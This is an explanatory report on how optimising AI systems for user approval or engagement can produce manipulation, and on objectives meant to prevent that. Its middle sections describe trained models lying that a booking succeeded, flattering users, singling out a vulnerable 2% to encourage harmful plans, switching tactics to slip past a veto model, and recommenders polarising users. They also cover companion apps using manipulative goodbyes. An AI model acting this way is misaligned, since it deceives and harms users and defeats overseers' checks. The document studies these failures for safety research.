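Most of these experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot, and paid participants will read messages that a voter would delete. In the 2025 opinion experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect the full fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people find such conversations interesting once they have started, but it doesn't show that they would start one unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it may be difficult to get the same attention outside a survey.

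Suppose a campaign's bot texts 100,000 people and 2% of them have a full conversation. If the conversation raises signing by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign gains about 394 signatures. A simple message that all 100,000 people read would gain 500 signatures if it raised signing by only half a point. People who choose to answer the bot may also differ from the paid participants in the experiments. If those who answer are mostly supporters, the effect on signing could be larger than in the experiments and the effect on opinions smaller.

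Persuaders can reach people without paying them. Campaigns already use AI to send text messages, and researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum whose users hadn't agreed to an experiment. The company behind a popular assistant has an easier task, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. It could influence its users by changing the assistant's instructions.

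The effects fade, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

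How long persuasion lasts matters less when the operator wants a single action. A petition signature still counts if the signer's opinion later reverts, and a campaign can time its conversations for the last days before an election. To produce lasting changes in belief or habit, the assistant would probably have to talk to the same person repeatedly. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated persuasive conversations add up or whether people learn to discount what the assistant says.

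An assistant that people feel attached to would have more chances to persuade them. The AI Security Institute studied attachment over four weeks, using assistants that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Attachment was strongest with an assistant that was moderately relationship-seeking, rather than with the most relationship-seeking one.

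Gausen's summary calls this pattern "addiction-like", which may be too strong. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the evidence doesn't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Even without addiction, the gap between wanting and enjoying means that an operator that judges its assistant by how often people return could mistake growing use for growing satisfaction.

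## How training for a changed response produces harmful influence

A high approval score can mean that a system served people well or that it changed them, as the first section explained. Training can reward both, because it strengthens whatever the system did before users approved. An assistant can earn more approval by giving better answers, making its users easier to please, driving away users who are hard to please, or finding the few who approve of almost anything. This can happen without anyone intending harm or the system understanding what it is doing.

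### Amplification without intent

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes it worse. The training uses a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and it keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

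new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model flatters a mistaken user 10% of the time and corrects them 90% of the time, and that flattery scores one point higher. Training with β = 1 raises the share of flattery to 23%, β = 2 raises it to 45%, and β = 3 to 69%. The formula only multiplies probabilities, so it needs no motive. It also can't create flattery from nothing, and it has little effect on a model that is already almost certain to correct the user.

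Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. Human feedback therefore doesn't always teach flattery, though raters may find it harder to reward honesty on matters of opinion, where they can't look up the answer.

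Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the problem should be worst when users rate the answers to their own questions, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

### Changing the audience

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads to the second outcome. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method can't detect the benefit of acting on it. If a recommender learns from one click at a time, its incentive to drive away unpredictable users is hidden, because the benefit comes later and is never credited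 to the recommendation that caused it.

Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that happens to make its users more predictable scores well, so the training method copies it, even though its own learning rule doesn't account for the future.

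In one simple test, an action took half a point from the learner immediately and gave it a full point at the next step. Learners trained only on the current step should avoid that action. They almost always did without the copying, but they often chose it with copying and a large population.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Copying made its predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system may look safe because it can't yet exploit the effect.

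Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, where showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment doesn't measure how much influence real articles have. It does show that the training method affects how far a system exploits its influence on people. The researchers also tried moving each learner between separate groups of users, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

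Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined recommenders that plan for long-term engagement. Such a system can benefit from shifting users' preferences if the shift brings more clicks later. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected preferences.

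In the simulation, every user received 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what a left-wing user liked. It showed mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter, which made the user more partisan, then left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already preferred.

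Showing the right-wing articles first can gain more clicks than it loses. Suppose eight of them are enough to bring the left-wing user to the limit. Showing them in place of left-wing articles loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks, but fifteen left-wing articles afterwards bring in an extra 15 × 0.35 = 5.25.

The polarising effect is again an assumption, although Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on studies of social media users. They also found that a much simpler recommender, which chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. They conclude that training can produce a recommender that tampers with users even when a safer one would do about as well. But the simpler recommender must also have polarised its users a little, because its ten random articles would include about three from the opposing side.

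Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, described earlier, showed that a real feed can shift political opinions. It didn't test whether those shifts made it easier for the algorithm to meet its objective, which would be evidence of user tampering.

The traffic-smoothing cars could not have learned anything like this, because the simulated drivers behind them never changed. A controller that kept learning on real roads might learn it, because the average fuel use in its reward would fall if impatient drivers moved to another lane and calm ones stayed, even if traffic across all lanes burned just as much fuel.

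### Finding the people who are easily moved

A system can also learn whom to treat differently without changing anyone. For example, suppose honest answers please 60% of an assistant's 1,000 users. Harmful flattery pleases only 50% of 980 of those users but 95% of the other 20.

| What the assistant does | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 588 | 12 | 600 |
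| Flatters everyone | 490 | 19 | 509 |
| Flatters only the 20 | 588 | 19 | 607 |

Training would discourage flattering everyone, because that loses 91 approvals. But flattering only the 20 gains seven, so training rewards the assistant for telling the two groups apart. Average approval rises from 60% to 60.7%, which an operator could easily attribute to chance or a small improvement.

The assistant can increase total approvals through flattery even if it identifies the 20 vulnerable users only roughly. Flattery gains an average of 0.35 approvals for each vulnerable user and loses 0.1 for each of the others, so it raises the total whenever more than about 22% of the users it flatters are vulnerable. The group's small size also gives its members little protection. Flattery raises their approval rate from 60% to 95%, and a model that can recognise them from what they write can learn from that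 large difference.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this happening in simulation. They repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The model had already had safety training and began with almost entirely acceptable behaviour. Within a few rounds it learned to do harm in four settings:

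- As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through. The users couldn't see the error.
- Asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. The simulated users enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.
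- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted encouragement.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Gameable users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared without those hints.

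User ratings are riskier in this respect than ratings from paid reviewers, because users' own messages reveal much more about them. A model usually has no information about the reviewer who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many reviewers share.

### What vetoes and safety data did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could think the problem was solved.

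The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto conversations it considered harmful, which removed them from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the vetoes caught most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users still ended up without a booking, and the veto model was less able to recognise this behaviour as harmful.

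When the researchers asked the trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't show what the model's goal was. But someone who checked the reasoning only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harm.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to be exploitable. Similar training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, up to a version with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one model. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn through training to pick out a vulnerable minority of users, if such users exist and show signs of being vulnerable. They don't measure how many real users would reward harmful answers.

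Later work tested rewards from whole audiences. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), language models competed for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training them to win gave these results:

| Setting | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
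| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models behaved harmfully despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. The figures are relative, so disinformation on social media could still be rare after nearly tripling. The audiences were simulated, and real customers or voters might punish deception either more or less than the simulated ones did.

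### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

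It is well established that the update made the model more sycophantic and that its training included the new reward. The claim that the reward caused the sycophancy is an inference, which OpenAI calls an "early assessment". Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a comparison of versions of the model trained with and without user ratings.

OpenAI had also adjusted the model's default personality, which is another plausible cause. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training alone made models give more wrong answers, by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 when the user had stated a belief. A developer can therefore make a model more sycophantic without using anyone's ratings, by giving it a manner that people like.

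User approval affected the decision to launch the update as well as its training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, and the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. But the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Choosing between models by what users like is similar to the copying in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, except that people make the choice and the process is slower. It can favour a model that flatters people even if nobody trained the model on users' approval.

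### What users reward in real conversations

Anthropic has published evidence on what real users approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them, or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

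In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for harm.

This supports the weakest assumption in the simulations, that some real people approve of answers that are bad for them. It doesn't show that training on approval caused those answers. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and some users may want to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people who left ratings had changed.

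*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, argues that rewarding affirmation teaches models to treat agreement as emotional support. It cites reports of people whose delusions grew while an assistant kept affirming them. These reports illustrate the danger, but they can't show whether preference training was responsible in any particular case.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

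Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a scripted farewell.

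An average of 37.4% of the replies in five of the apps used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others said that the chatbot needed the user or hinted at something worth staying for. A few described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies.

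The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the neutral reply, but by less.

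Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and several other tactics got people to reply partly by making them angry, so the extra time wasn't a sign of enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in about three-quarters the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite to the chatbot. The researchers had paid the participants and told them to say goodbye, so the experiment shows that the tactics can delay people but not how much time they add in everyday use.

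The cause of the apps' behaviour is less certain than its effect, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from optimising the models, developers' instructions or an unplanned result of fine-tuning. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character may be possessive because its creator wrote it that way or because the model is imitating fiction. Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but it differs from the others in purpose, ownership and business model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the profit motive.

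A company could find the most effective tactic without intending to manipulate anyone, just by testing different farewells and keeping the one that works best. In a final experiment, people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Replies in which the chatbot described restraining the user or claimed to need them made people more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both time spent and complaints would therefore probably drop the clingy replies and keep the "one more thing" message, which held people longest.

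## What objective to give a system that changes people

An operator who doesn't want a system to turn people into easier customers has to give it an objective that doesn't reward that. For most software, the operator can ask whether people got what they wanted, but that question has no single answer when the software has changed what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can obey the earlier Alice or the present one. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose it learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She now eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied,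 but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

### A model in which the person can change

The dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, replaces the single reward function of an ordinary Markov decision process with a separate one for each state of mind a person might be in. It keeps the ordinary model's states and actions, but three parts are new or different:

- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
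- T, the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the system's action
- R_θ, one reward function for each θ

Because the transition function T covers θ, which determines the person's reward function, the system's actions can change how the person scores the same event. Sometimes one policy is best under every reward function the person could have, so the designer can use any of them. If no such policy exists, the situation is "normatively ambiguous". Adding θ to the ordinary state would help the system predict people but wouldn't settle which of their reward functions it should optimize.

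In this two-period example with made-up numbers, an app can either leave a person alone or change their tastes. If it changes their tastes, the old self lives through period 1 and the new self through period 2, but each self can rate both periods.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, as either self rates it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Changed, as the old self rates it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
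| Changed, as the new self rates it | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The change lowers the total from 10 to 6 by the old self's ratings, but raises it from 10 to 15 by the new self's. If each self rates only the period it lives through, the total with the change is 4 + 9 = 13.

These same numbers could describe a music app that turns a casual listener into a devoted pianist or a feed that turns a casual reader into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would welcome the first change and regret the second, even though the scores are identical. A designer therefore can't always choose the right objective from the mathematics alone.

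### Eight candidate objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. The results below assume that the person's tastes would have stayed the same without the app.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each moment | Change (13 against 10) | Favours changing people whenever later ratings repay the cost |
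| Final reward | The self at the end, looking back | Change (15 against 10) | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave alone (6 against 10) | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Leave alone (6 against 10) | Gives up on helping people improve beyond where they were heading |
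| Constrained real-time reward | The self living through each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leave alone | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step at a time | Leave alone (4 against 5) | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer declares correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
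| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leave alone (the old self objects) | Often permits only doing nothing |

Developers who assume that preferences are fixed still end up with something close to one of these objectives, usually without choosing it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the standard method for training chatbots, acknowledges that preferences constantly drift and that a model of them at best reduces their many dimensions to a single number.

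A recommender that learns to maximise long-term clicks has an objective that resembles real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would always want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. His first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest total score by converting him.

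*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also proves a more general result for a person with two possible selves and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person's long-run average rating is higher than the system could achieve without the change, real-time reward favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead. In the two-period example, the change loses one point at first and gains four in each later period. Even if it lost 100 points at first, the gains would exceed the loss after 26 later periods.

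People compare chatbot answers after reading them, so chatbot training is closer to final reward and can reward the kind of flattery described in the previous section. In Bob's example, final reward favours manipulation even if the system plans only one step ahead.

Initial reward, which scores the system by the preferences a user starts with, seems safer because the system gains nothing by making the user easier to please later. A developer might learn a user's preferences once and then train a therapy chatbot to satisfy them. But if the user endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot will encourage that thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. Updating the reward later may not help, because if the chatbot has locked in the user's preferences, he may express the same ones again.

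Initial reward can also favour changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him because only his original self's ratings count.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by the ratings of every self the person could become, a condition called unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any self without making another worse off. In the two-period example, the change lowers the old self's rating from 10 to 6, which is enough to rule it out. If the old self rated the change at 5 + 6 = 11, both selves would gain and the app could go ahead.

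This rule lets some of a user's possible future selves veto a change when perhaps they shouldn't be able to. An app that helps people stop smoking would have to satisfy the most committed smoker its user could become. The rule also needs a clear definition of "doing nothing". For a chatbot, that could mean having no conversation, but a feed has to show posts in some order and a car in traffic has to drive at some speed.

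### Penalising the shift

A designer can avoid choosing one self by penalizing the system for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose doing this before a recommender is released to the public. They train a model of how users respond on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how tastes would develop under the new recommender. They compare the simulated changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be particularly harmful.

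They use two crude versions of a safe shift. In one, the person keeps their initial tastes. In the other, tastes develop as they would if the person saw a random selection of items, which stands in for having no recommender. The system then maximises

value by current tastes + ν₁ × value by initial tastes + ν₂ × value by "natural" tastes

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe tastes count. In the two-period example, initial and natural tastes are both the old self's. With ν₁ = ν₂ = 1, changing the person scores 13 + 6 + 6 = 25 and leaving them alone scores 30. With both weights at 0.25, the change wins by 16 to 15. The penalty therefore prevents the change only if the designer gives the old tastes enough weight.

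Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They gave all three terms equal weight and let the recommender learn from the users' true behaviour.

| Score per user | One step ahead, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
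| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one place. The penalty largely prevented this. The higher sum is weak evidence of success, because the system was trained to increase it. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, a large loss for a platform that earns money from engagement.

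In practice, nobody knows users' true preferences, so an operator would have to rely on the response model. When the researchers trained a recommender on simulated interactions without a penalty, the response model estimated its sum at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, so it could help an operator choose between the two, even though it greatly understated how bad the unpenalised one was.

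The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users may change in more complicated ways. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, which too much weight on initial tastes would produce. The music app's purpose is to change users' tastes, so a strong penalty would stop it from working.

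### Ignoring gains that come through the person

A system can also leave people's preferences out of its calculations more selectively. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary state, which the agent may use to earn reward, and delicate state, which it may not. State is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate interference with it could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since a designer may have no right to rank them.

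A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

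If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent does take the short path. It can use a changed situation but has no incentive to cause one. In the two-period example, a version that holds the person's tastes fixed at their starting point scores changing them as 4 + 2, so it leaves the person alone.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study, in which training changed users' interests. They treated interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to gain from users' loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. Users' interests then changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

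The simulated users' interests still changed, because they grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender showed users the same topics more often, so it changed their interests faster, even without an incentive to. This also helps explain why moving recommenders between groups of users failed in the earlier study. The moves eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which caused more change.

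Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But the content that most interests a particular user might also radicalise them, and an agent with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show it.

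The calculation is also difficult. Beyond a single step, experiments can't identify the effect of an action along only some of its paths, because nobody can observe the same person both changed and unchanged. Designers have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions about how people would have developed.

### Planning less far ahead

A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to change someone now in order to benefit later. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the one-step recommender moved users less than the long-term one did, but still in the same direction.

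*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* separates three effects of planning further ahead. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps. It also gives the system more time to make up for any reward it gives up to influence someone. But it makes the system account for delayed losses too. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

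A walking app like HeartSteps would have the same problem if it counted only the steps in the next half hour, because it would miss how the effect of its prompts fades. No single time horizon removes every bad incentive, so the designer has to know how quickly each kind of harm appears.

*MONA* (2025) describes a compromise: the agent optimises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent therefore has little reason to learn a long, obscure strategy that the overseer wouldn't approve of, although it can still exploit the overseer's mistakes in judging a single step. For the music app, a human or another model has to judge at each step whether a growing love of the piano is an improvement. The method makes the system easier to control, but it doesn't settle whose view of the change should count.

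### Goals the system cannot rewrite

A system that learns its goal from people while pursuing it can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Because banking is the easier way to earn reward, the child has a reason to ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions can push the expected goal in one direction.

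If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, because the goal depends on facts the learner can't control.

Even an unriggable process, in which no action changes the expected goal, can be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the expected goal hasn't changed. But the agent can expect to score more by making the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

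The researchers built the career example as a small grid where a robot could collect money (worth 10 points under the banker's reward) or a stethoscope (worth 1 point under the doctor's). Each step cost 0.1 points. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot avoided them. Until it asked them, its learning rule treated the two goals as equally likely, so going straight to the money had an expected score of 4.9. The actual score was −0.1 under the doctor's reward, which was the correct one. An assistant whose reward depends on users' stated wishes could similarly avoid asking a question if the answer would make its job harder.

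A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever goal is written in an envelope an hour from now. It could write the goal itself. But if it has to maximise the goal that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by changing what is in the envelope.

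Preventing a system from rewriting its goal doesn't protect the people it tries to influence. A chatbot that can't change the goal "collect as many signatures as possible" could still pursue it by frightening or deceiving everyone it talks to. The designer still has to decide which methods the system may use on people.

### Choosing on behalf of several selves

Philosophers encountered this problem in decisions such as having a child, which can change the preferences a person uses to judge them. *Transformative Experience*, an encyclopedia entry, describes experiences that teach a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change their core preferences. In the two-period example, the initial self's rating of 2 for life after the change may be only a guess about an unfamiliar life, which weakens the case for letting the initial self decide.

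Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, asks when a government may nudge people towards such a change. Asking them afterwards whether they prefer it isn't enough, as the first section noted, and asking both before and after can also fail. In one of his cases, a childless person values the life of a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. After adopting, they would value the two at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after, but adopting leaves them with a life they value very little.

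ParetoUD has the same flaw. Both selves rate parenthood above its alternative, so a system that nudged this person to adopt would satisfy the rule. The rule requires only that each self prefer the change, so the fall from 120 to 12 does not affect the result.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their ratings. Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter. Adopting then scores 99, less than the 120 for staying childless, so the nudge is illegitimate. In another case, a person values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Adopting then scores 38, more than the 12 for staying childless, so Pettigrew would allow the nudge even though the person currently prefers to stay childless.

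In the two-period example, these weights give the change a score of 8.25, compared with 10 for leaving the person alone. With equal weights, the change scores 10.5 and is the better option. The result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew accepts that outsiders may not know them and that many people have never settled them. He suggests a nudger could estimate them from what people say and how they have chosen in the past. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may already have influenced this evidence.

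A system could also exploit this method by making people's future selves very enthusiastic about the change. With a quarter of the weight on the future self, the app could justify the change by making that self rate it above 22. The averaging assumes that different selves' ratings are comparable, which may not be true when, for example, someone has just joined a cult.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that asking whether people judge themselves better off gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with either option. Measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, though the resulting lives may be hard to compare. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, look for a different standard for nudging people whose preferences depend on the nudge.

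The philosopher Agnes Callard offers another way to tell the pianist from the conspiracy theorist. According to *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019), she describes aspiration as rational work towards caring about something whose value a person only partly grasps. Someone who takes piano lessons to learn to love music is changing their own values. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that learning to value something new is different from satisfying values one already has. The rating this person gave to playing the piano before the lessons would therefore not reflect what they are trying to do.

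On this view, an objective should take account of how the change happens and the person's part in it, which totals like 6 and 15 leave out. The DR-MDP can't directly represent a wish to acquire a different preference, because its reward functions rate actions and events but not changes from one reward function to another. "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" suggests adding such ratings. A music app could then count the user's wish to love the piano separately from how much they enjoy practicing scales today. But a feed could exploit these ratings by first persuading users that they wanted to become more political.

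Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment* and propose controlling how preferences develop. They separate short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can conflict and change at different speeds. They argue that a system should keep the development of these preferences coherent, grounded in good evidence and endorsed on reflection, with limits on manipulation. These criteria give designers more to check than a single score, but "endorsed on reflection" doesn't specify which self does the reflecting. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people about their preferences partly shapes their answers. For example, people judge a medical treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its death rate.

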